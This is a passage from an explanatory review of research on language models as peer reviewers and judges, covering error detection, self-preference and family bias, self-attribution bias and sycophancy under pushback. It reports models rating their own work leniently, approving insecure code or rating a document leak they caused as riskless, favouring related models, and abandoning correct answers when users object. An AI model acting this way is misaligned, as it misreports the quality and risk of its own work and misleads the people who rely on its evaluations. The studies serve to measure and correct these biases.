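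The survey has other limits. Participation was voluntary, and everyone knew which review came from a model. Committee members gave about 71% of the responses on model reviews, while authors gave about 65% of those on human reviews, so the overall gaps partly reflect who was responding. Authors preferred the model more strongly than committee members did. One possible reason is that the model reviews contained no score or recommendation, and authors may find it easier to appreciate a list of faults when no low mark comes with it.

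Models can also check human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, which had 11,603 submissions. An hour after a reviewer posted a review, a system of models commented on any passages that fell into a set of problem categories. It did this for more than 20,000 reviews. The reviewers knew that the feedback came from a model and could ignore it, and the system did not edit the reviews itself. Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of the feedback from differences between reviewers.

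### Planted errors

Survey answers are opinions, and a criticism can impress an author and still be wrong. A stricter test is to plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer finds. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues did this with 607 human reviewers, who assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained deliberate methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found only about 27% of the errors.

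In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California published results for 15 language models on the same test. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the weakest model found more than half, according to Geekweek's Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The older papers may have been in the models' training data, so the team added 58 trials published in 2026. The best detection rate on these was 99%.

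The Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) adds that the newer trials contained the same 14 types of error as the old papers. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. These judges might favour the winner because it comes from the same developer, but the fixed key limits how far they can. They also gave a high score, 94%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

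The human figure probably understates what referees can do. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair for this reason, since a model does not stop looking. The models also benefited from present-day guidelines for clinical trials. A fairer test would give today's referees the same papers and ask for a complete list. They would surely do better than 27%, though reaching 96% would take a very large improvement.

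Model reviewers have improved just as rapidly in economics. To check 1,000 policy evaluation papers that their project had generated with AI, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, wrote a codebook of research errors and measured each model's *recall*, the share of known errors it finds. Early reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

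That 99% applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper had several, which matters because bad papers often have more than one. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show when a person could safely skip checking their work. The codebook covers only the kinds of error its authors anticipated.

### False alarms

A reviewer that accused every trial of every possible fault would find all the planted errors, but its reviews would be useless. The detection rate, or recall, therefore needs to be considered alongside *precision*, the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are sound. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert help assess precision, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so they have no precision figure for the model that achieved 99% recall.

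The CMU Paper Reviewer project compared three public reviewing systems on 78 papers, as part of work in which scientists judged individual criticisms. The last two columns below come from multiplying the number of criticisms by the precision.

| System | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Sound, per paper | Unsound, per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
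| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

OpenAIReview produces more than twice as many sound criticisms as the CMU system, but an author has to pick them out from nearly eight bad ones. An author with a month to revise may want that longer list, while an editor with 50 papers probably wants the CMU system's shorter one. The CMU researchers were testing their own product, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

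When allowed up to 15 criticisms per paper, the system achieved a best F1 score of 58.6%, far below the near-perfect detection in the planted-error tests. F1 is an average of precision and recall that gives more weight to the lower of the two, so at least one of them was no higher than 58.6%. A planted error has a definite answer, but scientists can raise many different points about a real paper, and a reviewer has to guess which of them matter. Even so, by the scientists' judgments, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

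### From criticism to verdict

These results seem hard to reconcile with the agreeableness bias of the models that judged student feedback. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. The judges of student feedback had to give a verdict. But rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, the AAAI reviews had no scores, and a reviewer can find a planted error without recommending rejection.

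After writing a sharp criticism, a reviewer still has to decide how much the fault matters and whether to lower the verdict. Suppose a clinical trial has 14 faults, one of which, a broken randomisation, makes its result worthless. One reviewer lists all 14, with the randomisation ninth, and recommends acceptance after small changes. Another notices only the randomisation and recommends rejection. The second reviewer gives the editor the right answer, despite detecting only 7% of the faults while the first detected 100%.

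Some of the referees in the 2008 study may have been like the second reviewer. If each paper contained all 14 types of error, a 27% detection rate means they found nearly four on average, which could easily be enough to reject the paper. A detection rate alone does not prove that a reviewer's verdicts are good or bad, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

The AAAI survey suggests that models are weaker at weighing faults than at finding them. Respondents complained that the model overstressed minor issues, and Biswas and colleagues list ranking issues by significance among its limitations. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the model found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, but only 13.8% said that the review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. So at least 32.8% credited the model with a hard-to-find concern and did not report changing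 their minds. Some of those concerns may have been minor, and some readers may already have had a low opinion of the paper. Still, the gap shows that people, too, can accept a criticism without changing their verdict.

Models similar to the successful critics can be generous when researchers ask them for verdicts. In a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, following the conference's reviewer guidelines. GPT-5 and an older model, o3, accepted about two thirds of the papers, and the other four accepted nearly all of them. The conference had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. The comparison is loose, because the 137 manuscripts may have included a larger share of accepted papers than the full pool did, but the sample would have to be very unusual to justify accepting nearly all of them.

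GPT-5 powered the AAAI reviews that respondents praised for finding technical errors, but in the study by Fichtl and colleagues it gave ICLR papers much higher scores than human reviewers did. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 finds serious faults and then gives high scores despite them, because the papers were different and the AAAI system had tools and several rounds of checking that a plain request for a score lacks.

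Georgantas's comparison is closer because AIPR and the short prompt used the same model on the same papers, and AIPR's extra checking did not make its verdicts stricter. But Georgantas compared scores with conference decisions and did not trace individual criticisms to the scores, so the study can't show at what stage the severity was lost.

Besides the stricter models described earlier, there are anecdotes of models giving severe reviews. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked Claude to review a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal, and Turner recounts that it recommended rejection and two more studies. When Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's own paper, the review said they had overstated their conclusions. A second attempt, using King and Worthington's prompt, recommended major revision.

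A study has to record the criticism and the verdict from the same review to find where leniency enters. Furtmann and Gerard's *Beyond Sycophancy* comes close. It used 20 short excerpts from the methods sections of clinical research, ten with one major flaw and ten sound, and examined whether models endorsed the flawed excerpts, whether they passed the sound ones, and what revisions they recommended. The recommended revisions depended on the model's vendor and the interface used to access it. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's strictness varies with its setup. However, a short excerpt with one flaw is much easier to judge than a whole paper with many.

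The same approach would work on whole papers. A researcher could take a sound paper, plant one fatal error in a copy, and have a model review and score both versions in separate sessions. If the review of the flawed copy never mentions the error, the model failed to find it. If the review describes the error correctly but the score barely falls, the model found the error and was lenient in scoring it. Repeating the test with trivial errors would show whether serious errors lower the score more.

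## Do model judges favour their own work?

Developers often ask a model to grade answers written by itself or a closely related model. A judge shows *self-preference* when it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for this by comparing the win rates that models gave themselves with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought their data were too limited to settle the question.

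Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked the effect to self-recognition. GPT-4 identified its own summaries of news articles more often than chance would predict, and the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own summaries. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the effect is real, and their estimates have shrunk.

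### Why a raw lead proves little

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and an answer key shows that A's answer is better on 60 of them. A then judges all 100 pairs and picks its own answer 60 times. If those are the same 60 questions, A has shown no bias, but a researcher who saw only the verdicts would report a 20-point lead (60 to 40) and might call it self-preference. To pick each model's answer 50 times, A would have to get at least ten verdicts wrong.

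*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) paired Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so Qwen seemed to favour its own answers. But a panel of three other models, which the researchers used as their trusted standard, gave Qwen 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers.

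### Subtracting the quality

The panel's verdicts, which Chen and colleagues call gold judgments, give a simple correction:

self-preference gap = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the gold judges give it.

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 made up the panel. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel agreed with them on 74.

The smallest judges looked worst by this measure. The version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave itself 41.7 points too many, while the version with 14 billion gave itself only 2.1 too many. Chen and colleagues sensibly advise using larger judges, but these figures do not show that small models favour themselves. A judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would give itself half the wins. If it deserved only 8% of them, its gap would be 42 points even though it had no preference for its own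 work.

A judge may also use a different scale from the people it is compared with. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allowed for this with a regression, which splits each score that a judge gives into parts:

judge's score = judge's usual level + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own work + bonus for relatives' work.

The usual level absorbs general leniency, so a judge that adds half a point to everyone's work does not look biased. The sensitivity absorbs the narrowing of scores seen earlier with conference papers. The own-work bonus is then the extra credit a judge gives itself over an answer that people rated just as highly. (The full equation also has a term for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness or faithfulness.)

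In a study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three trained people also rated each answer. The bonus that models gave their own answers was positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was close to zero for two weaker Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B, which marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness. The bonuses were small, but most average scores were between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.0, so a small bonus could change a ranking. The researchers note that a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the bias.

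The human scores are the weak point, because the raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was partly because nearly all the answers got high marks. The regression gives noisy human scores too little weight, so some of a strong model's real advantage can be counted as part of its own-work bonus. This may have inflated the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the stronger models, but it is less likely to explain the bonus for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main results also held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

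### Would the judge pass anyone's wrong answer?

Neither correction fully accounts for incompetence. Suppose that A, in the earlier example, picks its own answer on all 60 questions it won and also on 15 of the 40 it lost. Its gap from the answer key is 15 points. Those 15 errors might come from favouring itself, or A might be unable to tell that its answers are worse, since it has just got those questions wrong.

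Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by changing the author. They took the questions on which a judge's own answer was inferior and replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If A picks the replacement 15 times out of 40 as well, it has no self-preference. If it picks the replacement only five times, ten of its 15 errors need another explanation. In general,

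excess self-preference = chance of picking its own inferior answer − chance of picking another model's inferior answer.

They applied this control to data or set-ups from four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or the reverse. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured effect.

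The reductions behind that average vary widely between judges. Some exceed 100%, meaning the judge was harder on its own inferior answers than on other models', and these offset the judges that kept a large bias. The table shows a selection of results, in percent and percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Picks own inferior answer | Picks another model's inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
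| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Everyday requests | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the huge gap from the gold judgments, behaves like the coin-tosser and picks an inferior answer about half the time, whoever wrote it. The larger Qwen models still clearly prefer their own work on several tasks, so accounting for competence reverses the trend with size, and larger judges tend to show more self-preference than small ones. Some of the large figures come from few questions, because strong models seldom give the inferior answer. The 20-point figure for Qwen2.5-72B on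 mathematics comes from 20 questions, although its results on exam questions and code also show self-preference.

The GPT-4 row uses the same kind of summary task on which Panickssery and colleagues based their case. GPT-4 passed other models' inferior summaries far more often than its own. It may have been harsher on its own work, or the other models' summaries may have been better than the ones they replaced, since both only had to lose to the same rival summary.

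That worry applies to the whole method, because two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test twice, once using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's and once using only models of similar ability. The results were consistent but less precise. The method may also overcorrect. If a replacement comes from a sibling model that the judge also favours, subtracting it removes part of the bias the test is meant to detect.

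### Newer judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that can read images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models captioned 4,500 pictures and scored their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each captioner's average score, the researchers found that each of the 12 rated its own captions higher than the average judge did.

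The adjusted scores are in standard deviations, so they show that a judge stands out from the others but not how many marks it adds. They also don't control for competence. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an exceptionally high mark to its own caption, which contained an invented detail. A judge that misreads a picture once will probably misread it the same way again, and would accept the mistake even in a caption it didn't write.

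*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, eight of them released in 2026. To remove writing style as a factor, the test had each model choose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Each model did this 30 times. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

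Self-preference averaged 0.18 points after the researchers adjusted for the general quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The raw scores had seemed to show strong preferences. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others', GPT-5.5 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly.

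Dropping judges after seeing their scores can look like cherry-picking, so Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let each have its own bias. The average bias was again indistinguishable from zero, but the judges varied widely. A typical 2026 model may therefore have no self-preference on this task, while individual models may favour their own choices or mark them down. The task was choosing story ingredients, which is very different from grading code, so the findings may not apply there.

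### Favour for relatives

*Family preference* is the same favour shown to output from models from the judge's own developer or lineage. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it in the GPT and Claude judges but not in the Llama and Mistral ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to two older Claude models.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared text from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. This gave 9,312 verdicts, none of them by a judge on its own text.

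A fairer way to test for favouritism is to take one candidate family at a time and check whether its own judge supports it more than the other three judges do. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest repeats the error of the raw lead, because it ignores differences in strength between families. Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% of the points on offer and the other families 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge seemed to have none.

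| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) So Yi's judge had favoured Yi, but Yi's weakness had hidden this. As an independent check on quality, two human annotators compared the answers without knowing which models had written them. The estimated family effect stayed about the same when the researchers added the human verdicts to a regression on the comparisons where the annotators agreed.

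The average difference of 6.7 points can affect the result when two candidates are close. A panel with one judge related to a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons, though favouritism may not explain all of these differences. The size of the effect also depends on the panel, as the average difference fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

### Does the judge recognise itself?

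Several of these results count against the idea that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. Some judges favoured text from other models in their family, and they cannot have done so because they recognised it as their own, though they might have recognised its resemblance to their own. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries, but it did not favour its inferior ones once researchers compared them with other models' inferior summaries.

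The story ingredients give weaker evidence. Each model had consistent habits of selection, and a simple classifier could identify the selector 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Yet on average the judges did not favour their own selections. But nobody asked the judges whether they could tell which selections were theirs, and Chae and colleagues suspect that the traces were too faint for them to notice.

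The correlation in the 2024 study has another possible explanation. A model may both recognise its own summaries and rate them highly because their wording is what it would be likely to write.

### A taste for familiar text

That explanation is measurable. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

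perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the text's tokens).

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that model judges overrate their own writing because they overrate text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting each token of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own writing normally has low perplexity for that model because it consists of tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

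The family study fits this well. Text by a judge's own family had an average log probability of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the favour, since training on certain answers may lead a family both to assign them high probability and to correctly rate them as good. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to make text more predictable without making it better.

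Experiments that rewrite the answers come closer to testing cause. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both candidates' answers in the same lively style while keeping their content. The gap with gold judgments fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Style therefore seems to account for much of the gap, though the rewriting may also have made the two answers closer in quality.

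In the story-ingredient experiment, the judges did not favour their own selections, which Chae and colleagues argue should be the most familiar to them. This result counts against a preference for familiar ideas. It does not test a preference for familiar wording, because the researchers supplied the sentences used in every selection.

Such a preference could put human authors at a disadvantage. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write 100 more papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then scored both sets in a simulated review process, acting as the three reviewers, the author replying to them and the area chair. The process accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

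The difference in average score was much smaller, 6.21 to 5.94. The pass mark of 6 fell between the two averages, so a gap of about a quarter of a point led to a difference of 29 percentage points in acceptances. Even equal scores would have been suspicious, because the models had saved time by predicting their experimental results instead of running the experiments, and their papers reported these predictions as findings.

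Human annotators did not share the model reviewer's preference. When asked which paper was better in each of 15 pairs, they chose the human's 56.7% of the time and the model's 33.3%. But these pairs had the largest gaps in score, where the reviewer was likely to make more errors, so people might have agreed with it more often on the other 85.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but not the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. This is better evidence of a style effect than the comparison of whole papers, because the research stayed the same. Some of the gain may be deserved, since clear prose makes a paper better. But King and Worthington's rewriting check showed that a preference for model prose does not explain every result in models' favour.

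The scores depended on more than wording. Human papers whose abstracts contained more negative terms, such as those about bias, risk or limitations, tended to score lower, while model-written papers with more of these terms tended to score higher. The models described even these subjects in positive language, and the reviewer may have been responding to the tone. About 5% of the human papers were still below the pass mark after five rounds of revision, whereas all the rejected model-written papers had passed after two.

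### When the judge is cast as the author

The work a model is asked to judge is usually in the user's turn of the conversation. But when a programmer asks a coding assistant to write a change and then check it in the same conversation, the work is in the model's own earlier turn.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models judge the same work when it appeared in their own turn and when it didn't. Judges often rated code as more correct, and actions as less risky, when these appeared in their own turn. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure code change there. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large shifts towards harsher ratings of a model's own work were five to ten times less common.

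The bias was strongest for bad work, so it raised scores and also made the ratings worse at separating good work from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, it distinguished working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

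The same judge rated the same work each time, so neither the quality of the work nor the judge's ability can explain the difference. The format alone doesn't explain it in the coding tasks either, because Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the researchers placed GPT-5's code in Claude's turn, as though Claude had written it. The bias was generally strongest when the judge had produced the work itself, although in some of the computer-use tests it also appeared for actions the researchers had written.

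People behave in a similar way. Khullar and colleagues cite psychological research on commitment, in which people put more money into a failing course of action because they chose it, and later remember their choices as better than they were. A model has no reputation to protect, but developers train it to continue a conversation coherently, and finding fault with its last message may go against that training. This is a guess that the study did not test.

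Telling a judge in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings for code labelled "yours", code labelled "another model's" and unlabelled code typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

The second experiment by Chae and colleagues seems to contradict this. They took story selections that a judge had rated about equally when blind and told the judge that each was either its "own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the 1-to-7 scale than those labelled as another model's, and the true author made no detectable difference. All ten judges scored self-labelled work higher. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections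 labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the former, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the latter.

The two results are closer than they look, and the labels may have the same modest effect in both studies. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues compared the labels' effect with one several times larger, which made half a point look negligible. Chae and colleagues had 4,800 matched ratings, enough to detect a small, consistent shift.

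The task probably matters too. A label has more room to influence a score for the originality of a story premise than a judgement about whether code has a security flaw, because originality is largely a matter of opinion. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the self label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. The two studies also used different models, and nobody has yet tested both cues, the label and the earlier turn, on the same judges with the same work.

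### Loyalty, taste or error?

Loyalty would mean that a judge favours work because it is the judge's own. The label experiment comes closest to showing this, but the judges were just as generous to a rival's work under a false label. Judges also don't always favour their own brand when the labels carry brand names. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores from three companies' judges and the name Gemini lowered them. Gemini therefore marked down work labelled as its own.

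Shared error explains most of the self-preference that early studies reported. A model that gets a question wrong often cannot recognise that the answer is wrong, even when another model wrote it. Much of the harm remains under this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B had a 34% chance of voting for other models' inferior mathematics answers, so even without self-preference it would have voted for about a third of its own inferior answers.

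The self-preference that remains after the controls looks mostly like shared taste. It extends to related models, varies with how predictable the text is, and shrinks when both candidates write in the same style. The bias toward work in the judge's own turn is separate, since it appears even when the text and the judge are held fixed. It is the best evidence here of leniency that depends on whose work is under review, although it seems to come from the conversation more than from any lasting preference for the model's own kind.

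Most of these studies can underestimate shared preferences, because they use models to decide what good work is. If every model favours the same kind of prose, a panel of models will score that prose highly, and a judge that agrees with the panel will seem unbiased. Only a comparison with people or with an answer key can reveal the problem. In the simulated conference, Li and colleagues also tried reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, and these too favoured the papers that DeepSeek had written. Choosing a reviewer from a different company would therefore not have prevented the favouritism.

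## Do model reviewers give way to objections and reputation?

A reviewer can also favor an author who objects to the verdict or is well known. Kwak described both pressures on bank regulators. Models could be open to either, through sycophancy toward the person addressing them or deference to a famous name.

### An objection from the user

Authors often answer their reviewers. Programmers reply to comments on their pull requests, and machine learning conferences routinely let authors respond to reviews before the final decisions. A judge that sees both sides at once compares two texts, but a model in one of these exchanges has already given its review, and the person it is supposed to help now tells it that the review is wrong.

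Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much a model's choice between two answers depends on whether one is presented as a user's objection. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions in fields such as medicine and logic. For each model, they collected questions on which another model had disagreed, and presented the rival answer and its reasoning in two ways. In one, they sent the rival answer as the user's next message and then asked the model for its final choice. In the other, they showed the model the question, its own answer and the rival answer in a single request, and asked which answer was more accurate. The model's own answer was right about half the time, and whenever it was wrong, the rival answer was right.

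The table shows how often models switched to the rival answer, in percent.

| Model | Leaves a right answer: user objects | Leaves a right answer: side by side | Leaves a wrong answer: user objects | Leaves a wrong answer: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
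| Average of all eight | 45.2 | 31.1 | 66.4 | 55.7 |

Seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4o-mini, switched more often when a user objected. The argument was the same in both settings, so its quality cannot explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that models defer to the user, but they may also give extra weight to what they read last, which in a conversation is always the objection.

Whether this readiness to switch does harm depends on how often the reviewer was right to begin with. At the average rates in the table, a reviewer that starts out right half the time ends up right about 61% of the time after users object in conversation, and 62% after a side-by-side comparison. If a reviewer starts out right 90% of the time and every answer meets an objection, its accuracy falls to 56% in conversation and 68% side by side. These figures are probably too pessimistic for easy questions,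 because the study used only questions on which models disagreed.

Kim and Khashabi also tested a user who stated what the answer should be without giving reasons. This changed the models' answers 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for the full argument. The researchers conclude that casual assertiveness sways models indiscriminately, which is true of some models. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 97.5% of its right answers and 97.8% of its wrong ones, but GPT-4.1 gave up 46.6% of its right answers and 82.1% of its wrong ones. GPT-4.1's gap of 35.5 points is wider than its 26.3-point gap in the side-by-side test, so it changed its answer more readily but was also better at doing so when it should. Perhaps the bare assertion made it reconsider without another model's faulty reasoning to mislead it.

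### Correction or surrender?

A reviewer should change a verdict when the author offers good evidence, so a count of changed verdicts does not distinguish a diligent reviewer from one who gives in to any complaint.

To distinguish deference from justified revision, an experiment needs both correct and mistaken criticisms. The reviewer should receive two kinds of reply to each criticism, one that offers real evidence and one that merely disagrees. A diligent reviewer withdraws mistaken criticisms, most readily when the evidence shows the mistake, and keeps correct ones whatever the author's tone. The experiment also needs a control in which nobody objects, because models sometimes change an answer when asked the same question again.

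Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built several of these features into a test of eleven recent models. They replayed conversations consisting of a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback, both with and without the pushback, for a total of about 760,000 replays. The difference between the two versions is the effect of the pushback. They did not repeat the side-by-side comparison, so it is unclear whether current models still show the gap that Kim and Khashabi found.

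When no one objected, the models mostly kept their earlier answers, and did so more often than fresh attempts at the same questions would have matched those answers. This fits the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models judge work more leniently when it appears in their own turn. A user's objection therefore works against an existing tendency to keep the earlier answer.

Six of the models also did arithmetic problems, where every changed answer moves either toward the truth or away from it. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed many answers under pressure. Sonnet 4.6 mostly redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections, and at least 84% of those reworked answers were right. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers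 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When its replies showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

Written reasoning in an earlier turn does not always help a model respond correctly to a challenge. When Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with an error in Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn, the model often defended the wrong answer, more often than when they planted only the wrong value. It still corrected itself in 57% of replies to one kind of challenge and 38% of replies to another.

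The researchers also used 240 short moral stories, measuring only whether a verdict changed, not whether it was right. The wording of the pushback mattered a great deal. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when a user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly questioned the verdict without proposing another. Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points under stated opinions and 22 under mild questioning. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 did not shift under either. An editor therefore could not use a single sycophancy score to choose a steady reviewer.

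Models also gave way more, by nearly 40 points, on stories where their repeated answers had been divided than on stories where those answers had always agreed. If the same holds for scientific papers, authors' objections will have the most influence on borderline papers, where a small change in score can decide the outcome.

### When authors reply to reviews

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI reviews science* that AI review systems give way to confident replies that offer no evidence. Such replies give a reviewer little reason to change a verdict, so giving way to them looks much more like deference than correction.

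Human reviewers also change some of their scores after authors reply, and nearly all of the changes are increases. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared scores before and after replies at the 2024 and 2025 ICLR conferences. In 2024, 17% of scores rose, and in 2025, 23% did. About 1% fell each year.

The average human score rose for 51% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Not all of the unchanged scores reflect a considered decision, because about half of the human reviewers never joined the discussion, and some may not have read the author's reply. A human reviewer who ignores the reply does not show better judgment than a model that gives way to it.

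*From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) reports that the overall score rose or fell in 29.7% of 3,006 human reviews after authors replied at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. Most of the changes were half a point, but about two thirds of these half-point changes crossed a boundary that might change the paper's recommendation.

Human reviewers may respond to evidence. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to sort the ICLR replies by type, and found that replies that clarified a point with evidence were more likely to precede a higher score than vague or generic defences were. Diligent reviewers would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the evidence raised the scores, since good papers have more evidence to support them.

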